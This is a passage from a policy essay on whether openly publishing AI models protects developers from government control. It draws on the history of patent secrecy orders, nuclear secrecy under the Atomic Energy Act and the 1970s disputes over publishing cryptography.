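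Publishing under a restrictive licence might not keep a government from using the model as it likes. Section 1498 also covers copyright, and the owner's remedy is again a claim for money. Courts have yet to decide whether weights count as copyrighted works. If they do, a developer whose licence forbids military use could probably seek compensation from the Army but could not get a court to stop the use on copyright grounds. A lab that had published its weights for free might also struggle to show what that use was worth.

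The patent record is also selective, because it includes only inventions that the government let their owners publish. The government never relied on Section 1498 for inventions it wanted to keep from rivals. Officials could put those under secrecy orders before a patent appeared, and the Atomic Energy Act keeps some nuclear inventions out of the patent system altogether.

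## Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the American government keep an invention from the public even if it does not want to use the invention itself. The Act is therefore the clearest legal example of the denial motive, and the government has used it long enough that there are statistics and court cases to examine.

Congress first granted this power in 1917, when it let the Commissioner of Patents withhold a patent until the end of the war if publishing it might help the enemy. Congress revived the power in 1940. After the Second World War the patent office lifted more than 6,500 orders, but by 1951 it again had nearly 2,400 in force. The 1951 Act, which President Truman signed in February 1952, made the power permanent.

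### From filing to order

An inventor comes under the Act by applying for a patent. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), and only a few dozen of its staff work on secrecy. These staff screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy.

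If the Commissioner thinks that publishing a patent application might harm national security, the patent office shows it to the defence agencies. DTSA, the Pentagon office that handles these reviews, sends applications to the armed services and returns their recommendations, according to its page *Patent Security Reviews*. If any agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner must order secrecy. The statute sets no test beyond the agency's opinion (U.S. Code, *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*).

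Under a secrecy order, the inventor may not describe the invention, in any form, to anyone who didn't already know about it, including the inventor's own employees. According to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a chapter of the patent office's manual, the inventor must also warn any US citizen in the country who had already heard about the invention that the order exists and carries penalties. If the inventor had told a foreigner, the inventor must not mention the order to that person and must report the conversation to the office.

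Secrecy orders come in three types that vary in strictness. Export-control orders cover unclassified technology with military or space uses and leave the owner fairly free to use it inside the United States. Orders on classified contractor work apply to companies that have a security agreement with the Pentagon and require them to handle the application like any other secret document. General orders cover everything else and forbid disclosure to anyone without written permission, though the patent office often attaches a permit that relaxes this.

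Examiners keep working on a patent application under a secrecy order, but the patent office won't grant the patent while the order lasts. An order runs for one year, and the agency that requested it can renew it any number of times. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders continue without renewal, and Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept them in force this way until 1979. Agencies now renew most orders every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

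An inventor can ask the patent office to lift a secrecy order and, if it refuses, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The office passes the request to a defence agency, so those who wanted the secrecy help decide whether to end it. In *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), USPTO expects about five requests a year to lift an order and twenty to modify one or permit a disclosure, with more than 6,500 orders in force. In *Your patent sucks* (2026), the patent attorney Steve Hansen says that inventors can't ask a court to lift an order.

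Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly publishes an invention covered by a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The patent office can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends any claim for compensation.

Congress also restricted inventors from patenting abroad first. For an invention made in the United States, the inventor needs a licence to file in another country until six months after filing at home. An inventor who files abroad without one can lose the American patent, and doing so wilfully is a crime. An American application counts as a request for the licence, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The rule concerns patent filings, so an inventor doesn't need this licence to publish a paper.

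### Who receives the orders

The figures for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, which end on September 30, come from *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table that Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, compiled from patent office reports. "John Doe" orders apply to private inventors, meaning people or companies whose invention the government has no property interest in.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
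|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

Hansen gives the total number of orders and the number of private inventors for 2025. The counts of new and lifted orders come from a weaker source, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article evidently updated since that date. The new orders minus the lifted orders exactly equal the change in the total.

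Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new secrecy orders between 2020 and 2024, or about one in nine. Most of the rest cover inventions from government laboratories or government-funded contractors. The Federation of American Scientists describes secrecy in those cases as "the government silencing itself".

The jump in 2024 follows the same pattern. The Navy requested 168 of that year's orders and the Air Force 113, and together they account for most of the increase. Between 2023 and 2024, export-control orders rose from 84 to 145, general orders from 26 to 102, and orders on classified contractor work from 8 to 94. Another nine orders in 2024 covered classified applications from allied countries. None of the year's orders applied to a private inventor, so the jump is not evidence of a campaign against outsiders. New orders fell to 102 the next year, within the range of 85 to 132 a year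 that USPTO's *Invention Secrecy Activity* records for 2015 to 2019. The jump looks more like the services catching up on their own contractors' work than a lasting change of policy, though the figures alone aren't enough to be sure.

A private inventor is now very unlikely to receive an order. Hansen has practised for more than 25 years without seeing one. But this depends on how agencies use their discretion, which has varied under the same Act. In 1991 private inventors received 506 of 774 new orders, in fields that included lasers, semiconductors and software. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the criteria that agencies now apply aren't public, so an AI developer can't check whether its work meets them.

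### What an inventor can recover

The Act provides compensation for damage caused by an order and for any government use of the invention. An inventor can claim it once the patent office has found the invention patentable. The agency may settle, or it may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair and leave the inventor to sue for the rest.

James Linick, a semi-retired engineer who designed shells that correct their own course in flight, sought compensation for a secrecy order on one of his inventions. He had sold two patents to the Swedish arms maker Bofors for $2 million in 1995, and in February 2002 he applied for a patent on an improvement. The patent office issued the secrecy order that August on the Army's recommendation. It found the invention patentable in December 2007, and Linick filed a claim with the Army in March 2008. The Army gave him no substantive answer for almost three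 years, and by then he had sued for $2.5 million. The case went to a three-day trial in October 2011.

In *Linick v. USA*, Judge Wheeler (2012) awarded Linick nothing. Linick had to prove that the order had caused him actual damage. In the years before it, he had approached the Army and several arms companies, but none had shown serious interest. After the order, he met officers in Japan with only a business card to show them, which put the colonel in a bad mood. The judge blamed the language barrier for that failure. Talks in India, Thailand and South Korea also failed, and no foreign official cited the order as a reason.

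Linick had never asked for permission to show the invention to a buyer. He argued that the order had kept him from forming the business relationships he needed in order to ask. Wheeler replied that he could not "have it both ways". This reasoning is hard on inventors, because few buyers commit themselves before they know what they are buying. Linick's record before 2002 suggests that he might have sold nothing anyway, but an inventor with a better product would face the same problem of proof. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2013.

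At trial, an Army patent lawyer testified that the Army had no interest in developing Linick's inventions and wanted only to keep them out of the wrong hands. The patent office warns applicants in its manual that a secrecy order does not indicate that the government values an invention or will adopt it.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied for a patent in 2007 and received a secrecy order in 2009 at the Air Force's request. In 2014 they sued for compensation and asked the court to strike down the Invention Secrecy Act. In *Damnjanovic et al v. United States Department of the Air Force* (Parker, 2015), the judge let the compensation claim proceed but dismissed the First Amendment claim because the government had already lifted the orders. Three months later the government paid the couple $63,000 to settle the case. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military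 Secret* calls this a rare instance of payment to private inventors in the Act's 65 years.

The largest sum went to Honeywell, which sought compensation for both a secrecy order and the government's alleged use of its technology. The government agreed to pay $75 million, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' judgment in *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (2014). Government use leaves evidence such as contracts and equipment, whereas an inventor who claims for secrecy alone has to prove that sales would have happened without the order.

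A secrecy order therefore costs the state very little. Suppose it costs 1, since a few dozen officials run the system and inventors seldom collect compensation. If the order cuts the chance that rivals get the invention from 1 to 0.1, the state gains whenever it values keeping the invention from rivals (D) at more than about 1.1. A ban on release with the same effect, which cost 10 in the simple model, is worthwhile only if D is above about 11. The low cost of orders may be why agencies suppress inventions that seem "fairly mundane" once released, in the words of Aftergood, quoted by Financial Advisor.

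### Publishing without filing

The Commissioner can order secrecy only for an invention described in a patent application, and the defence agencies see only the applications that the patent office shows them. An inventor who publishes without filing therefore has no secrecy order to break. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that inventors can avoid the risk of a secrecy order only by giving up patent protection, according to Courthouse News.

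Inventors who make their money by selling patents, as Linick did, would have nothing to sell if they published their designs unpatented. A radically open lab loses much less, because it intends to give its work away. Publication also makes it harder for anyone else to patent the same idea later, which is the main protection such a lab would want from a patent.

An inventor can publish first and still get an American patent by applying within a year, though many other countries don't allow this. By then a secrecy order would have little left to protect, and the patent office's rules let inventors ask for an order's removal on the ground that the invention is already in print.

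This protection is incomplete because an order also covers unpublished details. Suppose a lab publishes a paper about a new training method, applies for a patent on it, and plans to release the code a month later. An order could leave the paper public and still block the code's release. Publishing the weights might not disclose the method at all, because weights seldom reveal how the developer trained the model.

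Filing a patent application before publishing gives officials notice of the invention and time to order secrecy. They have sometimes been slow, taking six months to issue Linick's order and almost eighteen to issue the Damnjanovics'. Under the Act, an applicant may publish until the order arrives, and a lab that released a model within days of filing would usually have done so before the agencies read the application. Inventors who file and then keep quiet while they look for buyers are the most exposed to an order. The short-lived 1978 orders on encryption inventions by George Davida and Carl Nicolai also resulted from patent applications.

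The voluntary review of AI models before release gives officials early notice, as a patent application does. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt, so open labs have no step equivalent to filing an application. Congress could create one by requiring every developer to report planned releases and letting an agency forbid them.

A law of that kind would probably face a stronger constitutional challenge than the Invention Secrecy Act has, because it would restrict people who only want to publish and have asked the state for nothing. Patent applicants have at least asked for something valuable and accepted the state's procedure, much as Monsanto did with its pesticide data. Even so, secrecy orders on private inventors look like prior restraints, and the Federation of American Scientists calls them arguably inconsistent with the First Amendment. No challenge has yet overturned the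 Act.

The Act also does little about inventions made abroad. Under its rules, the patent office doesn't show those applications to the defence agencies. Allied governments can pass on their own secrecy orders by treaty, but a Chinese lab's invention goes through ordinary examination. An American inventor could be ordered to keep an idea secret while a foreign rival describes it in public. In the model, that raises *q*.

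### Whether other laws catch the publisher

For weapons technology, avoiding the patent office mostly wouldn't free a developer to publish, because another law would forbid it anyway. Export-control orders apply to technical data that the owner already couldn't freely send abroad. Wheeler noted that even if China had wanted Linick's designs, export law would have barred him from selling them there. Posting such designs online would give every foreign army access to them. A proposed Pentagon rule described by the Federation of American Scientists treats public disclosure as "the same as providing uncontrolled foreign access".

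The objection is much weaker for civilian software, because the export rules exclude most of it once it is public. Before release, officials can still act under those rules without waiting for the developer to apply for anything, as they did with a letter to Anthropic in June 2026. A similar letter to an open lab might stop a release faster than any secrecy order, though a court might not uphold the letter.

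Contracts also restrict publishing. A company with a Pentagon security agreement has to protect classified information whether or not it applies for a patent. According to the patent office's manual, this duty continues even after a secrecy order lapses. The proposed Pentagon rule would also have bound the department's employees, contractors and grant recipients when they handled unclassified military technology. So most of the inventors now under secrecy orders could not have avoided secrecy by publishing instead, because they were working for the government.

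An AI lab's government contracts can limit what it publishes. If it trains a version of its model on classified data for the Pentagon, it can't publish that version, but it can still release its ordinary models. The more government work it takes on, the more of its research falls under such terms. To stay radically open, a lab would have to turn down some contracts and lose the income, or keep that work separate.

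Most of these restrictions don't apply to civilian research published by a privately funded lab that does no classified work and files no patents. Nuclear research is the main exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act information can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even without a patent application, government contract or secrecy order.

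## Nuclear secrecy

Open publication did not keep the American government from taking control of nuclear technology. In the 1930s physicists published almost everything they learned about the atomic nucleus, usually within weeks. By the end of 1946 the government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country and every large plant that made them. By law, most nuclear weapons information was also secret, even if the government had played no part in producing it.

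In 1939 the leading nuclear research was done in university laboratories, so there was no company to seize. The case therefore shows whether publishing keeps a government out of a whole field, not whether it protects one firm from a takeover. The coming war would probably have drawn governments in anyway, but surviving letters and telegrams show what alarmed them and when.

### Szilard's secret patent

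In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in England, had the idea that if some element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles in atomic nuclei) each time it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself and release enormous energy. He applied for a British patent in June 1934 and later assigned it to the Admiralty, which ran the navy, to keep it secret. The patent office did not publish it until 1949.

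Patents are meant to make inventions public, but British law let an inventor give a military invention to the state without publishing it. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the AI safety research institute MIRI (2014) that physicists of Szilard's generation had also begun to use patents to assert control over their work.

The British government kept Szilard's patent secret for thirteen years, but Wellerstein, writing on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, found little in it worth hiding. The patent's main example couldn't have worked. In it, carbon and beryllium atoms pass neutrons back and forth, some of the neutrons in bound pairs that nobody had observed. Szilard did not know which element to use. An early draft came closer by mentioning uranium and thorium, but he took that part out.

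Szilard also proposed in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was impossible, suspected he wanted money from his patent, and disliked secrecy on principle.

### The appeal of 1939

In December 1938, in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium atoms, a process called fission. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct how physicists argued over whether to publish what they learned about these neutrons.

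Szilard, by then in New York, wanted secrecy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, warning that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

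The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He expected Joliot to give in eventually, because the Americans could read Joliot's results while withholding their own.

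At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it.

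Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and didn't expect everyone to keep to the agreement. If others published first, his group might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken American press release made things worse by suggesting that a group in Washington had already published the French result. On April 7 he cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

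The next paper from Paris, published in *Nature* on April 22, estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

### What the paper set off

Officials heard about the paper almost at once. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences at about the same time, perhaps for the same reason. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

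The paper may have sped up these programmes by only a few months. Fission was already public, newspapers had written about chain reactions, and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves. But few laboratories had both the equipment and the interest to do the experiment that spring, so withholding the paper might have delayed the programmes somewhat.

In the simple model from the first section, the state already knows U, the value of using the technology. Early in 1939 most officials had never heard of fission, so for them U and D were effectively zero. With R at 20 and C at 60, the gain from acting was −40. From the French paper they learned that the technology might be immensely valuable, but they got very little of that value, because they would still need factories and thousands of people to use it. If U rises to 80 while *a* stays at 0.1, and rivals have read the same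 paper, the gain becomes 32. Publishing a discovery can therefore attract a state when the publication shows how valuable a technology is without supplying the technology itself.

The closest equivalent in AI is a research paper on a powerful new training method, since published weights supply a working model.

Joliot's group also tried to keep control of its work. It filed two patent applications for a nuclear reactor within ten days of the April paper and prepared a third for a bomb.

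### Scientists censor themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. Szilard and Albert Einstein had persuaded the US government to set up a committee on uranium, and Szilard hoped it would also restrict publication. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

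Szilard had already held back his own paper on reactor design, and he then tried to stop Fermi from publishing a measurement that proved very important. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This makes it an excellent moderator, the material most reactors need to slow neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually made the same request.

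German scientists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, says the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had known the American result. Weart says only that publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also misled friendly scientists. French physicists who had escaped to Britain preferred heavy water too, and the British followed them.

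In another withheld paper, Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself split easily. The element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process Turner had described, and British scientists protested.

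The protest helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and sent the rest to a few researchers. It promised to publish those later with their original dates, so that nobody lost credit. Within a few weeks American fission research was completely censored without any government order, a year and a half before the country entered the war.

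Researchers ran this prepublication review themselves. It worked because nearly all important American physics papers went through a few journals. An AI lab that posts its own work online has no journal editor who could stop publication.

### The missing papers

The halt in publication also attracted attention. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that papers on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build a bomb. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

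Another Soviet physicist had reached a similar conclusion from published papers. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued that recent research, most of it published abroad, showed that a chain reaction was possible, and called for work on military uses. When foreign scientists later stopped publishing, Soviet scientists took that as another reason to ask their government to act.

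Neither letter created the Soviet bomb programme by itself, and reports from spies in Britain and America probably counted for more. But Flyorov's inference matters for a radically open lab, because people notice when such a lab stops publishing. If a government forbids it to release a model, outsiders learn roughly when the lab built something that alarmed officials, and they can guess what it does. They would see no change at a closed lab that received the same order.

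### Taking the patents

The US Army took over the American bomb programme in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project. The government built the plants and paid the scientists, so it could easily have settled for the right to use their inventions. Its early research contracts did roughly that, letting contractors keep their patents as long as they gave the government a free licence for military purposes.

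That summer President Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents as far as possible. According to the project's official history (Manhattan District 1946), officials renegotiated the old contracts to let the government decide who owned each invention, and applied the new terms retroactively to the start of each contract. By the end of 1946 they had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications. In 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told the public that all scientific and industrial staff had to assign "their entire rights" to their governments (quoted in Picker 2014).

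A licence would have let the government use the inventions, but ownership also let it decide who else could use them after the war. Wellerstein told NPR, in a report carried by WVIA (2008), that this was an attempt to get a patent monopoly on "an entire brand new industry". Officials worried that scientists, including Szilard, might use their patents to influence what happened to the bomb, and that a foreign inventor might patent something first. Szilard signed over his rights in a reactor patent only after General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, threatened to remove him from it. Wellerstein's article *Patenting the bomb* describes the patent programme as an improvised attempt at legal control.

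The French reactor patents were harder to deal with, because Joliot's group had never worked for the Americans. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *This Week in Nuclear History* tells how Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, took the problem to the patent commissioner in March 1942. Granting the patents would have published a description of a reactor and given foreigners a claim on the industry, while rejecting them might have led to a public court case. The commissioner instead put the applications under secrecy orders, and they lay untouched for the rest of the war. In 1959 an American court ruled that they were too vague to teach anyone how to build a reactor. Wellerstein thinks the patent office would probably have granted them in 1939 or 1940 if they had concerned any other industry.

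Fermi's most valuable patent was already public. It covered using slow neutrons to cause nuclear reactions, a method his group in Rome had discovered and published in 1934. The US patent office issued the patent in July 1940, and the first reactor, which Fermi built in Chicago in 1942, depended on the method. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) describes the inventors' attempts to get paid. Bush agreed on about $900,000 in 1945, but officials never completed the deal. After the war the inventors claimed $1.9 million, and in 1953 the government gave them $300,000.

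The government acquired the inventions Fermi made at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, for a token dollar. He earned more from the invention he had published before the government took an interest. Publishing it did not keep him independent, though, and he spent the war working for the government that was using it.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress made these wartime arrangements permanent with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which transferred control of nuclear energy from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act went further than any measure discussed so far because it covered property, inventions and information together.

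The Commission became the owner of every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities could stay in private hands. The Commission also owned all fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, whoever had produced it. Anyone who already had some was entitled to compensation and could keep it only with permission. Americans could not take part in producing such material abroad. Uranium ore could stay in private ownership, but selling or shipping it after it was mined required a licence.

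Congress still wanted private research to continue, so it told the Commission to give scientists enough material for widespread independent work, but never enough to make a weapon.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It also let the Atomic Energy Commission take existing patents and pay their owners. Critics attacked these provisions as Soviet. Two of the Act's drafters wrote in 1948 that it had created a "socialist island" in the middle of a private economy.

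The Act's most unusual provision created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covers everything about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of fissionable material unless the Commission has released it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Ordinary information becomes a government secret only if an official decides to classify it and the government owns, produces or controls it. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a private citizen who thinks of a weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

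The government could take so much in 1946 partly because it already controlled most of it. It had paid for the plants, most of the experts had worked for it, and it held their patents. In the simple model, C was very low then, whereas taking over today's AI companies would be very expensive.

### Publication by the government

The US government published a great deal about the bomb. A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth that became known as the Smyth Report. Smyth described the physics, the organisation of the project and the main ways of producing fissionable material. He left out the details of how the bomb worked and much of the industrial engineering.

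Groves approved the Smyth Report to make the remaining secrets easier to protect. Thousands of scientists were about to go home and give interviews, and once the report was published, they could discuss anything in it but had to keep quiet about the rest. But other governments also learned from it which production methods had succeeded, and Fermi's business partner, Gabriello Giannini, learned how valuable the slow-neutron patent had become.

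The secrets were worth less by 1954 because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear material for peaceful purposes, and the following year Congress replaced the 1946 Act. Private companies could now own and operate reactors under licence, apply for access to some Restricted Data, and patent civilian inventions. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. American suppliers stood to profit from the change, and Turchetti reports that foreign governments spent at least $20 billion on American nuclear products over the next ten years.

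In the model, *q* had risen because rivals now had the technology regardless of what Washington did, so withholding it achieved less. The government gave up its monopoly on reactors but kept the rule that weapons information is secret from the moment it is created.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had put the design together from public sources and interviews. The government said the article contained Restricted Data and won a preliminary injunction that stopped publication while the case continued.

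That September, while the government was defending the injunction on appeal, a Madison newspaper printed an amateur researcher's letter describing much of the same design. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court decided whether Congress may make privately produced information secret, and Secrecy News reported in 2001 that the question was still untested in court.

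The model gives the same result. For a state that mainly wants denial, the value of a ban on release falls from 62 to −10 once somebody else publishes, because *q* is then 1.

Still, the injunction held for about six months. Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs by then, so the delay mattered little. A similar order against an AI lab could matter much more, because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and the lab's model might lose its lead while the case was still in court.

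### Two private companies

KMS Fusion, of Ann Arbor, Michigan, used private money to try to develop energy from nuclear fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. The physicist Keith Brueckner, who helped found the company, had calculated that a laser beam could compress a small pellet of fuel until fusion began. A hydrogen bomb also works by compressing its fuel.

In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner recalled that Atomic Energy Commission officials told him in 1969 that the work was classified and that he had to stop. He and the company's chief executive appealed to the commissioners, who let the work go ahead under secrecy rules after a delay of a few months. Brueckner remembered the Commission as strict but fair, though Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression.

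The rules gave the government's own scientists an advantage. In 1972 researchers at its Livermore laboratory published a paper on laser compression that included points Brueckner had been forbidden to publish. KMS Fusion also waited from 1970 to 1981 for one of its main patents. The company announced in 1974 that its lasers had produced neutrons from fusion. Its main problem, which secrecy did not cause, was that its calculations of the energy needed to ignite a pellet were too low by a factor of about a thousand.

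Brueckner had worked on hydrogen bombs as a government consultant in the 1950s, and a scientist at Los Alamos accused him of stealing the idea. The Commission therefore had some reason to think he was using its secrets, even if he believed he had come to the method independently.

SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, is a clearer case of a private invention. Australian scientists developed it in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, and an American company, USEC, acquired rights to it. The process promised to be cheaper than existing methods, which also made it attractive to anyone who wanted to make a bomb. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy classified parts of it as Restricted Data, and the owners agreed not to contest the decision.

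In 1998 the department slightly limited its own power to classify privately produced information. Only the energy secretary or the deputy could do so, and they had to do it in writing and publish a notice. SILEX led to the first such notice.

The Federation of American Scientists at first called SILEX the only private invention ever classified in this way, then corrected itself after hearing from officials. One recalled the case of KMS Fusion, and another recalled a second laser method for separating isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass). The officials also pointed to a 1972 notice in which the Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to report as soon as a process worked. That rule let the government learn early about inventions by people who had never applied for a patent.

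SILEX's owners kept it after it was classified. General Electric and Hitachi later won a licence to build an enrichment plant in North Carolina that would use it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The state wanted to keep the method from others, and it could do that while private companies owned it. The owners gave up the freedom to publish, which mattered little to them because they wanted to sell the process, but a radically open lab would lose its defining policy.

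### Plants, people and physics

The government kept hold of some parts of nuclear technology much longer than others.

| What the state held | How well it held it | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants and large reactors | Very well, because they were huge, rare and easy to find | Large data centres and the factories that make AI chips |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Well, because guards can count it and nobody can copy it | Model weights, except that anyone with access can copy them |
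| Scientists | Partly, through contracts and security clearances | Research staff |
| Physics and weapon designs | For a few years | Training methods and algorithms |

Nuclear secrecy worked best when using the secret also required a material that was hard to get. Morland's article did not enable readers to build a hydrogen bomb, because they would have needed plutonium or enriched uranium to set it off. After the physics became public, the government could still control most of what people could do with it.

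A lab that publishes only research papers is in a similar position to the physicists of 1939. Others learn what is possible, but they still need a great deal of computing power to build it. Publishing weights is closer to giving away enriched uranium, because the expensive work is already done. No government has ever allowed a company to hand out enriched uranium freely, so the nuclear record suggests a state that came to see a model as a weapon would try hard to stop its release.

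Very few people have a peaceful use for plutonium, however, whereas hundreds of millions use AI models for ordinary work. The 1946 system also relied on a physical bottleneck that weights do not have, since data centres all over the world already have the chips to run a copied model. But training a new frontier model requires a rare and enormous facility, so a government that wanted to copy the nuclear system would probably start with the largest data centres, which it could find and guard.

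## Cryptography, from 1975 to the 2026 requests to AI labs

If publishing protects anyone from the state, it should protect people who work in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Governments could still guard plutonium once nuclear research was public, but an encryption method is a few pages of mathematics that anyone with a computer can use, so a government has little left to guard once the method is in print.

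American officials resisted the publication of cryptography for almost 25 years but failed to stop it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, led the resistance. In 2026 the NSA raised the issue of publication again, this time with a few AI companies, and got much more of what it wanted.

### A lock that anyone can close

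In March 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, published a draft encryption method for banks and businesses. IBM had designed it and the NSA had reviewed it. The method's key, the secret number that scrambles and unscrambles a message, was only 56 binary digits long. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University calculated that a machine costing about $20 million could try every possible key in about a day, and they suspected that the NSA wanted the key to be that short.

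With a cipher of this kind, the sender and receiver need the same key, and somebody has to get it to them safely. In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which gave two strangers a way to agree on a key over a line that anyone could overhear. They also described a system they couldn't yet build, called public-key cryptography, in which each person has two keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

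Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT built such a system, now called RSA after their initials, in the spring of 1977. The receiver picks two prime numbers and publishes their product, along with a second number. With the primes 3 and 11, the product is 33 and the second number can be 3. To send the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver keeps a third number, 7, private. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which is the original message.

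Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private number. Factoring 33 is easy, but in 1977 nobody knew a practical way to factor a product more than a hundred digits long.

MIT issued the method as a technical memo in April 1977. In August Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column. The inventors offered the memo to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and thousands of people wrote in. The government had paid for some of the research at both universities, so it could use the inventions free of charge. Officials therefore objected to publication because they wanted to keep the technology from foreign governments, whose messages the NSA hoped to go on reading, and not because they wanted to get hold of it themselves.

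### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published *New Directions in Cryptography*, to warn that its journals and conferences on cryptography might break the arms export rules. Those rules treated encryption equipment as a weapon and also covered technical information that reached foreigners. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, but journalists soon found out that he worked for the NSA. The Senate intelligence committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

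Meyer's letter had no legal force, but it led MIT to stop mailing the memo for several months while its lawyers considered the risk. MIT resumed by the end of the year. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at a Cornell University conference that October. A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman to speak instead, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Hellman read the papers with the students standing next to him.

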